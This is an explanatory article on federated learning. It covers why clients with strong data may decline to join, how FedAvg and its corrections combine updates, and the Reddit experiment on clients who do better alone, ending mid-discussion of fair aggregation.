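# Federated learning and the clients with the best data: how updates are combined, who gains, and why strong contributors may stay out

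## Federated learning and the choice facing a client with strong data

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that stay with several owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back the changed model but not the records. A coordinating computer combines the returned copies into a new version and sends it out for another round. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016, with mobile phones in mind. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted the method for problems where none of them has enough data alone.

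Federated learning works only if data owners take part, and their reasons to do so differ. An organisation with a large, carefully kept archive may already have a good model. Its updates may help it little while helping the other participants a good deal, and some of them may be its competitors. Incentives matter as much as algorithms in determining whether such an organisation joins and how much of its data it uses.

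### What stays, what goes out and what comes back

A large city hospital with a long archive of CT scans and two district hospitals with a few thousand scans each might all want a model that finds tumours. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) explains that copying all the scans into one database often fails because it requires many separate legal agreements, puts the computing and storage costs in one place, and gives an attacker a single target. Yet no hospital can easily do without the others' data. The United States had more than two million new cancer cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, had only about a tenth of them, and for a rare disease perhaps no single hospital sees enough patients.

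In a federation, each hospital is a client, a party that trains on its own data locally, so its scans never leave the hospital. A server sends every client the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each client adjusts the weights by training on its scans and returns the result, called its update. The server then combines the updates using a fixed rule called the aggregation, most often a weighted average, and the next round begins from the combined model. Training stops after a set number of rounds or when the model no longer changes much.

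*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines federated learning as a setting where clients keep their raw data and send only "focused updates", which carry as little information as the task allows. These updates can still reveal private data. In *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) describe attacks that use only the updates. Some test whether a particular person's record was in the training set, and others try to reconstruct the records. A hospital that joins therefore takes on a privacy risk, though a smaller one than if it had handed over its scans.

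### Why organisations hesitate and phones do not

Federations are either cross-device or cross-silo. Cross-device clients are phones or other gadgets, and Avent and colleagues put their upper limit at around ten billion. Cross-silo clients are organisations, typically between two and a hundred of them.

Google's phone keyboard is the standard cross-device example. A phone might report for training only when it is idle, charging and on wi-fi, and it will probably take part in a given task just once. Its owner makes no real decision about joining because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the training is part of the app and Google runs it automatically. The usual reward for taking part is the improved model, but Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022) note in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* that a phone may drop out before receiving one. Hardly any owners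 mind, because lending one phone among millions takes almost nothing from them and they are not in business against the other phones' owners.

None of these conditions holds for the three hospitals, and three banks would be even further from meeting them. An organisation has lawyers, budgets and long-term plans, and it knows who its partners are. If the city hospital leaves, the federation loses a third of its members and perhaps most of its scans. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that algorithms can reasonably assume compliance from phones but not from organisations, for which joining is a strategic decision.

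People who build such federations describe a similar problem. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 researchers, platform developers and staff of client organisations between May and September 2025. In industries where data give a company its edge, clients worried about intellectual property and about whether everyone would benefit equally. The interviews also suggested that clients with the least or poorest data often stand to gain the most, and that federations tend to form among organisations of similar size, where a fair bargain is easier to define. The sample was small and the study did not measure anyone's gains, but the interviewees have had to persuade real clients.

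Competition between clients is strongest in horizontal federated learning, where they hold the same kind of record about different people, as three hospitals with CT scans do. In vertical federated learning, clients hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one town might, and they are less likely to compete.

### Three models and data that differ

A client can end up with one of three kinds of model. A local model is one the client trains alone on its own data. The global model is the single model that aggregation produces for all clients. A personalised model fits one client but also draws on the other clients' updates, for instance when the client trains the global model a little further on its own data.

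If all clients had the same sort of data, the distinction would matter much less. Usually they have heterogeneous data, meaning data whose distribution differs from client to client. Engineers write "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed". Avent and colleagues sort the differences into five types:

- The inputs differ. People who write the same words still vary in slant and stroke width.
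- The labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give, occur at different rates. Kangaroos turn up in photographs from Australia and from zoos.
- The same label covers different-looking things. A parked car in winter is under snow in some places only.
- The same input deserves different labels, as when two people disagree about whether a sentence is friendly.
- Some clients simply have far more data than others.

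Hospitals can differ in several of these ways at once. One clinician interviewed by Kuo and colleagues mentioned obvious differences, such as the number of scans, and subtle ones, such as how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye.

The fourth type is the difficult one for a global model. If the right answer to the same input is "yes" at one client and "no" at another, no single model that sees only the input can be right for both. Avent and colleagues also give an extreme case in which every example at a given client has the same label. A model that always gives that label is perfect for that client and trivial to train, while a good global model for all the clients may be very hard to find.

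### What "high-quality data" can mean

People often describe clients in these federations as having "high-quality data", but the term covers three properties that need to be considered separately.

The simplest measure of a client's data is quantity, the number of usable examples it has. Another is cleanness, or how few of those examples are wrong. *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) treats the two as separate variables. The first is the amount of data a client contributes. The second, which the paper calls data quality, is the percentage of wrong labels, and the experiments vary it from zero to 50%. A hospital could have an enormous archive in which one scan in five is mislabelled, or a tiny one in which two specialists checked every label.

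The remaining property is fit, which depends on what the data is needed for. *Game of Gradients* (2021) distinguishes irrelevant data from corrupted data and judges both against the server's learning objective. In *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning* (2020), whoever requests the model supplies a benchmark model, which each client uses to select the part of its data that suits the task. Both papers judge fit by the needs of the party that wants the global model, but a client deciding whether to join also has its own needs to consider. For example, a children's hospital might be deciding whether to join a federation of hospitals that mostly treat adults. Its scans fit its own patients exactly. For the federation, they might be a distraction, or they might be the most valuable scans of all because they include the only examples of certain rare tumours.

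A client has strong local data when those data make its local model hard to beat, because they are plentiful, clean or unlike everyone else's. A client that is strong because it has a lot of data can help any other client with similar patients, but one with unusual data may have little to offer the others or to learn from them.

### The decision as a comparison

What a client gets if it does not join is its outside option. Usually that is its local model. Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning*, make this exact. Give client *k* a threshold ρₖ, the largest loss it will accept, where "loss" is a measure of the model's error on that client's kind of data. A natural choice for ρₖ is the loss of the model the client trained alone. The global model *w* appeals to the client only if

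fₖ(w) < ρₖ

where fₖ(w) is the loss of the global model on client *k*'s data. In words, the shared model has to make smaller errors on this client's own cases than the client's own model does. Doing well on the average case across the federation is not enough. Yashwanth and colleagues use nearly the same test with accuracy in place of loss. Their clients run it again in every round, on records they have kept out of training, and a client whose current local model does at least as well rejects the global one and sends no update.

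Accuracy is only part of the bill, however. A fuller version of the comparison would read:

value of the shared model − cost of taking part − privacy risk − loss from stronger rivals > value of the outside option

The drawbacks of joining are easy to underestimate. Before any training, the clients must agree on what their data fields mean. A participant in Kuo and colleagues' study gave the example of one client writing "location" where another writes "address". At a hospital, security staff must open the network to outside requests. The client also pays for computing jobs that others run on its machines, and Ellrott and colleagues warn that without limits these charges could become a serious burden. A client also suffers a loss when its update helps improve a competitor's product.

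An invented example shows how these terms can lead clients to different choices. Suppose the city hospital's local model finds 92 of every hundred tumours and the shared model would find 93, while for each of two district hospitals the figures are 78 and 90. Suppose also that the burden of taking part is equivalent to three tumours per hundred for every hospital, ignoring privacy and rivalry. Joining would give each district hospital a net gain of nine and the city hospital a net loss of two. The city hospital therefore stays out, even though the three hospitals would have had a combined net gain of sixteen. The shared model's accuracy may also have depended on the city hospital's scans.

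Now suppose the shared model finds only 91 for the city hospital. The hospital can keep using its own model, so a poor shared model does not by itself worsen its diagnoses. But it cannot recover the cost of having taken part. This is why small costs matter so much to strong clients. When the gain in accuracy is near zero, almost any cost outweighs it.

A client that stays out of training may also be able to buy the finished model instead of relying on its local one. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026) considers a client that can abstain, join the training or buy the finished model. If it joins, it receives the model's usefulness *U* plus a reward *r*, less its cost *C*. If it buys, it receives *U* less the price *p*. For a model of given quality, *U* cancels out, and joining beats buying only when r + p > C. A client that expects the finished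 model to be sold at a low price may therefore decline to help train it, even if it expects the model to be very good.

A client has to commit money and staff before the shared model exists, so it can't know all the numbers this choice depends on. Kuo and colleagues heard that decision-makers like to see federated training match a model trained on all the data in one place, but the law often forbids building that model. Clients have to rely on pilot studies with public or synthetic data and on their own guesses.

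### Joining, contributing and free-riding

The comparison above concerns the participation incentive, a client's reason to join at all. After joining, a client must also decide how much of its good data to train on and whether to send honest updates. The contribution incentive is its reason to use all of that data and send honest updates.

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) models this second choice simply. In each round, every client chooses how much of its data to use, trains on a random subset of that size, and reports the size to the server along with its updated model. A client can therefore join the federation but contribute only part of its data. The city hospital might sign the agreement, train on its routine scans and keep its rarest cases to itself. It would still receive the global model, and the scans it held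 back would continue to give its own model an advantage.

Free-riding means taking the shared model while contributing little or nothing to it. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, list some ways a client can hide it. The client can send back the model it received, or add a little random noise first so that the copy looks new. It can also subtract one global model from the next and present the difference as the result of its own training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) separates out "selfish" free-riders, which have private data and the means to train on it but choose not to.

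A strong client that stays out takes nothing from the federation, so it is not free-riding. A district hospital that honestly trains on all of its two thousand scans is not withholding anything either, although the city hospital may resent sharing the result with it on equal terms. Avent and colleagues raise this concern when they describe clients who fear helping competitors that contribute less and receive the same model. The federations that Kuo and colleagues heard about mostly avoid this dispute through contracts that ask every member for a roughly equal contribution. Such contracts guard against partners who hold data back, but they also exclude small hospitals that have no more to contribute.

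## Federated averaging: how many updates become one model

A client's benefit from a federation depends first on how the server combines the updates. The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The paper introduced federated learning when it first circulated in 2016.

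### One round, step by step

Suppose *K* clients hold *n* records between them, of which client *k* holds nₖ. For any setting *w* of the model's weights, let Fₖ(w) be the average loss on client *k*'s records. Training looks for the *w* that minimises

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w)

The factor nₖ/n makes every record count equally, so f(w) is exactly the average loss over one big database of all the records. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has that database. FedAvg approaches the minimum in rounds:

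1. The server picks a random fraction *C* of the clients and sends them the current weights, wₜ.
2. Each chosen client splits its records into batches of size *B*. For each batch it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. A number called the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.
3. After *E* passes over its data, known as epochs, the client sends its new weights back.
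4. The server takes an average in which each client's weight is nₖ divided by the number of records that the chosen clients hold together.

Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026) spell out the last division in *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping*. It matters whenever the server samples clients. If ten of a hundred equally sized clients took part and the server used their shares of *all* the records, the shares would add up to a tenth, and every number in the averaged model would be ten times too small. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) gives the alternative of drawing clients with probability proportional to the size of their data and then averaging them equally. The issue rarely comes up among organisations, since usually all of them can train in every round.

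FedAvg is a close relative of ordinary gradient descent. Let every client take part, and let each treat its whole dataset as one batch and make one pass. Client *k* then takes a single step, from wₜ to wₜ − η∇Fₖ(wₜ), where ∇ stands for the gradient. The server's average is

Σₖ (nₖ/n) [wₜ − η∇Fₖ(wₜ)] = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) ∇Fₖ(wₜ) = wₜ − η∇f(wₜ)

The shares add up to one, so the wₜ terms average to wₜ, and the weighted sum of the clients' gradients is the gradient of *f*. The result is the same step as gradient descent on the pooled data, but the records stay with the clients. McMahan and colleagues call this one-step method FedSGD and also use it with only some of the clients.

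*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes FedAvg as gradient descent with three additions: sampling clients, sampling records in batches, and taking many local steps between averages. The local steps are meant to reduce communication. A phone computes quickly but uploads slowly, so it makes sense to do more work in each round and run fewer rounds.

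### Why the average of two networks can be any good

Once clients take many steps, the algebra above no longer holds, and averaging two neural networks won't necessarily produce a good model. Two networks can do the same job with their internal parts arranged differently, so averaging them weight by weight can mix parts that do different things.

McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained two networks on separate random samples of 600 digits, making 20 passes over each, and then measured the loss of various blends of the networks' weights on the full training set. When the networks had started from different random weights, blending them gave a bad model. When both had started from the same random weights, the half-and-half average had a much lower loss than either network. In FedAvg, all clients start each round from the same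 weights, wₜ. The two samples came from the same pool of digits, though, so this test alone doesn't show what happens when clients hold different kinds of data.

### How many rounds it saves

The main experiments do include such clients. For the hardest split, McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had examples of only two digits. They also built a dataset from Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, and another from ten million social-network posts, with more than 500,000 authors as clients. The remaining dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of small photographs in ten categories.

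| Task and target accuracy | How the data were split | Rounds with FedSGD | Rounds with FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 99% | Shuffled | 626 | 18 |
| MNIST digits, 99% | Mostly two digits per client | 483 | 173 |
| Shakespeare, next character, 54% | Shuffled, equal shares | 2,488 | 192 |
| Shakespeare, next character, 54% | One role per client | 3,906 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 80% | Shuffled | 3,750 | 280 |
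| Posts, next word, 10.5% | One author per client | 820 | 35 |

The MNIST and Shakespeare figures for FedAvg come from the best setting tried. On the two-digit split, five passes with each client's whole dataset as one batch took 1,000 rounds, which was slower than FedSGD. Even the best setting cut the number of rounds by less than a factor of three, compared with a factor of 35 on shuffled data. It is still rather surprising that averaging helped at all when the clients had trained on different pairs of digits.

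The Shakespeare data showed the opposite pattern, with the larger saving on the uneven split. McMahan and colleagues suspect that this is because a few roles have very many lines, which makes long local training worthwhile. But with a very large number of passes per round, the Shakespeare model stopped improving or got worse.

FedAvg also ended up slightly more accurate. On shuffled MNIST data it reached 99.44% after 300 rounds, while FedSGD stopped improving at 99.22% after 1,200. On CIFAR-10 it reached 85% in 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training on the pooled photographs took 99,000 steps to reach the same accuracy, and in a federation each step would have needed its own round.

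These comparisons are all between ways of training a shared model, not between the shared model and the one a client could have trained alone.

### A weight for volume

The effect of the weights is easiest to see if the model is a single number. A large client has 9,000 records, and the value that fits them best, its local optimum, is 2.0. A small client has 1,000 records and a local optimum of 3.0. If both train until they reach their optima, the server computes

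0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1

The large client gets back a model that is 0.1 away from the one it sent. The small client's model has moved by 0.9.

Whether that move is good for the small client depends on why the optima differed. If the two clients have the same kind of patients and their optima differ only because of random sampling, 2.1 is the best available estimate for both. The expected squared error of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of records used. Going from 1,000 records to 10,000 therefore cuts the small client's error by 90%, while going from 9,000 to 10,000 cuts the large client's by only 10%.

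Suppose the patients really are different and 3.0 is the right answer for the small client. Then 2.1 is nearly right for the large client but badly wrong for the small one, which would do better training alone.

The weight nₖ/n measures only a client's share of the training examples. If many of the large client's labels were wrong and all of the small client's were right, the weights would still be 0.9 and 0.1. So a client whose data are strong because they are clean or unusual gets no more weight in the global model than any other client of its size.

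Volume weighting gives a large client with distinctive data one reason to contribute all of it. If the large client trained on only 1,000 of its records, and these still had their optimum at 2.0, the two weights would be equal and the model would land at 2.5, five times as far from its optimum as when it contributes everything. But this incentive is weak for a client that can keep using its own model.

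The amount of data a client holds also determines how many local steps it takes, which is E × nₖ/B. With five passes and batches of ten, the large client takes 4,500 steps in a round and the small one 500. Unless both have already reached their optima, the large client's model may move much further before the server gives it nine times the weight. Xiao and colleagues explain that plain averaging then favours clients that train longer and no longer minimises *f*. FedNova corrects this by dividing each client's change by its number of local steps before averaging.

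### Client drift

Even when all clients take the same number of steps, heterogeneous data can lead federated averaging to the wrong model. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls the cause client drift. The clients start each round from the same weights, but each local step moves a client towards the optimum for its own data. The average of their models therefore moves towards the average of their optima, which may not minimise *f*.

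In the example above, both points are at 2.1 if the two clients' losses rise equally fast away from their optima. Suppose instead that the large client's loss is (w − 2)² and the small client's is 9(w − 3)², so that the same error costs the small client nine times as much. Then

f(w) = 0.9(w − 2)² + 0.1 × 9(w − 3)²

has its minimum at 2.5. Clients that take one suitably small step per round will get there. Clients that train to completion will return 2.0 and 3.0 in every round, and the server will compute 2.1 every time, however long the federation runs. Here drift benefits the client with more records at the expense of the one for which errors cost more.

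Lowering the clients' learning rate reduces the problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* that, for losses of this simple shape, the gap is at most proportional to the learning rate times one less than the number of local steps, so it is zero when clients take a single step. But smaller steps slow training, and the purpose of local training was to save rounds.

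Karimireddy and colleagues tested how extra local training affects FedAvg on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, which they divided among 100 clients. They counted the rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. When they sorted all the data by label, extra local passes slowed training. FedAvg needed 258 rounds with one local pass, 428 with five and 711 with ten, and with twenty it had not reached 50% after 1,000 rounds. When they gave each client a random mix for a tenth of its data and sorted only the rest, extra passes sped up training, and the same four settings took 74, 34, 25 and 18 rounds.

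### Three corrections

FedProx changes what each client minimises. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, add a penalty to the local loss:

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − wₜ‖²

FedProx penalizes a client more the further its weights stray from those the server sent out, so the client stops short of its own optimum. The number μ sets how strong the penalty is. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg would normally drop. Li and colleagues report that FedProx improved accuracy by 22 percentage points on average where clients differed most. In the EMNIST test, FedProx was slower than FedAvg at every setting, but Karimireddy and colleagues had fixed μ at 1 and acknowledge that tuning could have helped.

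SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed themselves, corrects the direction of each local step. The client keeps a record cₖ of the direction in which its own data have recently pulled the model, and the server keeps the average *c* of these records. If *g* is the gradient on the current batch, the client's step becomes

w ← w − η(g − cₖ + c)

In effect, the client subtracts its own usual update direction and adds the average direction across all clients. With sorted labels and one local pass, SCAFFOLD took 77 rounds, while FedAvg took 258. Every update must include a second list of numbers as long as the model, and clients must store cₖ between rounds. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) points out that this storage requirement makes SCAFFOLD unsuitable for phones, which may take part only once. A hospital would not have this problem.

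Reddi and colleagues keep the clients' training the same but change how the server uses the average of their updates. FedAvg in effect applies the clients' average change in full. Their server instead treats that change as if it were a gradient and passes it to an adaptive optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight based on how much that weight has been changing. When the optimiser is Adam, the method is called FedAdam. According to their analysis, well-chosen learning rates reduce the effect of heterogeneous data but can't remove it.

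All three corrections concern where the shared model ends up and how fast it gets there, but none measures the quality of a client's data.

### How they compare in 2026

No method has clearly replaced FedAvg. In *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026) tested several rules with ten clients on three image datasets. FedAdam was the most accurate on MNIST but did poorly on CIFAR-10. FedProx was steady throughout, and taking the median of the updates instead of the mean worked best on a dataset of clothing images. Server momentum, a variant of FedAvg that carries over part of earlier updates, fell from 96% to 77% accuracy on MNIST when the clients' data became uneven. The runs lasted only 25 rounds, by which point FedProx had reached just 43% on CIFAR-10 with even data, so these rankings mostly describe early training.

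*FedVG* (2026) varied how uneven the data were. On COVID-19 images, FedAvg fell from 88.4% with nearly even data to 82.3% with the most uneven data, where FedProx scored 81.3% and SCAFFOLD 75.4%. In another setting, SCAFFOLD scored 75.4% and FedAvg 73.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) used phone data from several countries and found FedAvg slightly better than both FedProx and FedAdam after the longest training.

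SCAFFOLD's record is the most puzzling, because in theory heterogeneous data should not slow it down at all. Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*. The correction relies on gradients from the previous round, which are reliable only if gradients change slowly as the weights move. In deep networks on harder tasks, training tends to drift into regions where gradients change quickly, which makes the correction inaccurate.

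The experimental results fit this explanation. FedAvg had a lower training loss than SCAFFOLD in all six settings on CIFAR-10, where the effect occurs, while SCAFFOLD's loss was lower in all six on MNIST, where it does not, by a factor of about eight or more. SCAFFOLD's errors also rose and fell with how fast the gradients were changing, while FedAvg's hardly did. The experiments were small, with at most 1,250 training images in the loss comparisons, but they explain why a method can do better than another on easy data and worse on hard data.

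The amount of local training may matter as much as the rule for combining updates. When Xiao and colleagues tuned FedAvg, the best number of passes was two on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, where two passes made training diverge. Their own rule, FedStop, ends a client's training once the expected gain from another pass is smaller than a fixed penalty for the extra drift. Its average accuracy was never more than one point below that of tuned FedAvg. Where the number of passes varied during training, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients rose by four to eight points. An average over all clients would hide most of that improvement, which could determine whether the shared model is worth having for those clients.

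### Hiding the individual updates

With any of these rules, a server that can read each client's update can search it for private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose input is a list of the words that occur in a text. If a phone sends one gradient computed on all its data, the nonzero entries show exactly which words the owner has typed.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the combined update without seeing any client's individual update. In *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021) group it with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs private. It works here because the server needs only two totals to compute a weighted average: the sum of the clients' model weights, each multiplied by nₖ, and the sum of the nₖ.

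In the basic method, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, or mask, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. In the earlier example, the large client would contribute 9,000 × 2.0 = 18,000 to the first total and the small one 1,000 × 3.0 = 3,000. If their mask is 47,000, the large client sends 65,000 and the small one sends −44,000. The server can't interpret either figure alone, but they add up to 21,000, and dividing by 10,000 records gives 2.1 as before. Practical versions use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a masked number looks completely random, and they include a way to remove the leftover masks if a client drops out halfway.

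The protection from secure aggregation depends on how many clients take part. With only two clients, either can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. With three hospitals, any two can pool their updates and do the same to the third. An update from one phone among thousands is much better hidden. Secure aggregation conceals only the updates, and every client still receives the global model, so a company has as much reason as before to worry about improving its rivals' products.

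Masking individual updates also makes a careless or dishonest client harder to catch, because a server that sees only totals can't tell a careful hospital's update from a free-rider's random noise. FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedAdam can all work with totals, as can differentially private aggregation, which adds noise to the combined update. Taking a median or rewarding clients by comparing their updates doesn't work with this kind of masking, because the server would need to see each update separately.

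## The Reddit word-prediction experiment: clients who do better alone

Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, compared the shared model with a local one for each of 80,000 users of the discussion site Reddit. The local model did better for 7,377 users, about one in eleven, when the shared model was built by plain averaging, and for more than half when it was built with an aggregation rule designed to resist sabotage.

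### The set-up

The task was to predict the next word of a post, as a phone keyboard does. Yu and colleagues used posts from November 2017 by users who wrote between 150 and 500 posts that month. They trained on the first 90% of each user's posts and tested on the last 10%, so a model scored well if it could predict what that user wrote later.

The shared model was a small language model with ten million parameters. Training ran for 5,000 rounds with 100 users in each, so an average user took part about six times. The server gave all users in a round equal weight, however much they had written. For comparison, Yu and colleagues also trained a local model from scratch for every user, with 100 passes over that user's posts.

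In a second test, Yu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 clients, giving each its own mix of the ten categories. The photographs have no real owners, so no client had its own test set. Each client's score was the model's accuracy averaged over the categories, weighted by how common each category was in that client's training data. The clients had different proportions of cats and ships, for example, but the cats did not look systematically different from one client to another. On this milder test, plain averaging beat the local model for 99 of the 100 clients.

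### Two protections that limit each client's influence

With plain averaging, the finished model can reveal something about one user's text, and a saboteur can send a harmful update that the server averages in with the rest. Yu and colleagues tested a common defence against each of these well-known weaknesses.

The defence against leaks is differential privacy. It guarantees that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if any one user had stayed away. Let *Q* and *Q′* be two groups of users that differ by one person, and let *M* be the whole training procedure. Then for every set *G* of possible models,

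Pr[M(Q) ∈ G] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Q′) ∈ G] + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. To achieve this, the server first clips the updates. It treats each one as an arrow with a length and shrinks any arrow longer than a fixed bound *S* until its length is *S*. It then adds random noise to the average. Yu and colleagues set *S* to 15, so an update of length 60 would count for a quarter of its real size. They kept the noise small, because with more of it the model did not converge.

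To defend against sabotage, the server takes the median (the middle value) of the clients' updates instead of the mean, separately for each of the ten million weights. This helps because a saboteur who sends an enormous number can change the mean by any amount but has little effect on the median.

Both rules also limit the influence of honest clients whose data are unusual. Suppose three clients in a hundred send updates that raise a certain weight by 1, and the other 97 leave it unchanged. Averaging the updates raises the weight by 0.03, and raises it again whenever such clients take part. Taking the median leaves it unchanged in every round. Clipping shortens a large update but keeps its direction, which may be why the median did more damage. The table shows how many clients had a local model that beat the shared one, before and after each client adapted the shared model to its own data.

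| Aggregation | Reddit users, before | Reddit users, after | CIFAR-10 clients, before | CIFAR-10 clients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7,377 (9.22%) | 28 (0.04%) | 1 | 0 |
| Differentially private | 16,931 (21.16%) | 1,465 (1.85%) | 11 | 0 |
| Median | 41,720 (52.15%) | 14,809 (18.72%) | 34 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues see this as a basic conflict in federated learning. A shared model can serve unusual clients only if their updates change it, but both protections work by limiting how much any client's update can change it.

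The average user lost much less accuracy than these counts might suggest. Mean accuracy on Reddit was about 20% with plain averaging. Differential privacy lowered it by 1.4 percentage points, and median aggregation lowered it by 2.8. Yet with median aggregation, another 34,000 users did better alone, so many of them had probably gained only slightly from the shared model under plain averaging.

### Who did better alone

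The 7,377 users had fewer words to train on than others and a smaller vocabulary, and their sentences were unlike anyone else's. One example in the paper is a user who wrote "gucci gang" over and over. A local model learns that pattern quickly, while a model trained on 80,000 people is unlikely to predict it.

Users with little text were not always better off alone. Many of them wrote ordinary sentences in simple words, and their local models were poor because they had too few examples. The federation could make up for this because other people wrote in much the same way.

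So these users had strong local data only in the sense that their data were unlike everyone else's. The experiment provides much less evidence about clients that are strong because they have a lot of data, because Yu and colleagues included only users with 150 to 500 posts. No user had many times more data than the others, as a city hospital might have compared with its neighbours.

Yu and colleagues then retrained the shared model without the 7,377 users. Mean accuracy went from 20.02% to 20.01%. Even on the removed users' posts, it fell only from 20.30% to 20.08%. Under plain averaging, the shared model had apparently learned very little from these users.

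Here the federation could lose 9% of its members with little effect on the shared model, which complicates the usual worry that clients who leave take the most valuable data with them. But the result depends on who left. Tens of thousands of other people could still provide examples of ordinary English, whereas a federation of three hospitals might be unable to replace the one with data on rare tumours.

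### Adapting the shared model at home

A single phone can't change Google's aggregation rule, but it can keep training the model it receives. Yu and colleagues therefore looked for methods that a client can apply on its own.

The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which the client continues to train all the weights on its own data. But a few hundred posts are very little data for ten million weights, and the model may lose useful patterns from other clients' data. A variant called freeze-base retrains only the top layer.

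Multi-task learning treats performance on everyone's data and performance on this client's data as two tasks, and tries to learn the second without losing the first. Yu and colleagues used a technique called elastic weight consolidation, which minimises

(loss on the client's data) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (Aᵢ − Gᵢ)²

Here Gᵢ is a weight in the shared model and Aᵢ is the same weight in the adapted one. The Fisher information Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to the shared model's predictions, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The formula resembles the FedProx penalty, but FedProx penalizes changes to all weights equally, while elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to important weights more and lets unimportant ones move freely. The client computes Fᵢ from public data, so it doesn't need anyone else's posts.

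Knowledge distillation constrains the model's predictions instead of its weights. The shared model acts as a teacher and the adapted model as a student, which starts as a copy of the teacher. The student minimises

αK² × (loss on the client's data) + (1 − α) × (distance between the student's and the teacher's predictions)

After the word "good", the teacher might give "morning" a probability of 30% and "luck" 20%. Training penalizes the student when its whole list of probabilities differs from the teacher's. The temperature *K*, which Yu and colleagues set to 6, flattens both lists so that less likely words count for more. With α at 0.95, most of the weight was still on the client's own data.

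Yu and colleagues used the result from whichever adaptation method worked best for each user. By this measure, only 28 users still did better alone than with an adapted version of the plainly averaged model. Freeze-base, the method that needs the least computation, gave the largest total improvement for that model. With the two protected models, multi-task learning worked better for users whose local models were poor.

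The figure of 28 may be slightly low, because Yu and colleagues adapted the model for only 79,097 users. They left out 903 users with tiny vocabularies, very little text or a great deal of punctuation, the kind of users who might do better alone. Even if all 903 did, the total would be 931, or 1.2% of users.

On average, adaptation made up all the accuracy lost to the protections only for differential privacy on Reddit, where users lost 1.4 points and then gained 2.1. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that it made up the lost accuracy. With the median, Reddit users lost 2.8 points and regained 2.1. On CIFAR-10, the median lowered accuracy by 11.9 points and adaptation restored 6.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that some Reddit users had so little effect on the median model that it was a bad starting point for them, and a hundred further passes over their own posts did not make up for that.

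The gains from adaptation were also smallest for users with the best local models. The adapted model was usually better than their own, but not by much. Adaptation helped users with poor local models most, although they were already better off in the federation without it.

Adaptation gives users a reason to want the finished model, which is a weaker claim than Yu and colleagues' conclusion that it gives them an incentive to participate. The 7,377 users lost only 0.2 points when the model was trained without their help, so any of them who could download that model and adapt it locally would probably have done about as well without sending updates. Adaptation makes joining worthwhile only if the server withholds the model from those who don't join.

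### Why a fairer average doesn't help

Adaptation costs each client computing time, and a client with very few records can't do it well. A server might try to make it unnecessary by training a shared model that neglects nobody. Iacob, Gusmão and Lane (2023), in *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?*, tested this idea with aggregation rules that favour the clients with the highest losses. The main one, q-FFL, minimises

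Σₖ (pₖ/(q + 1)) Fₖ(w)^(q+1)

where pₖ is client *k*'s share of the data. The gradient multiplies each client's usual pull by Fₖ(w)^q. If *q* is zero, this is ordinary averaging. If *q* is 10, a client with twice the loss of another client of the same size pulls 1,024 times as hard before its own gradient comes into it.

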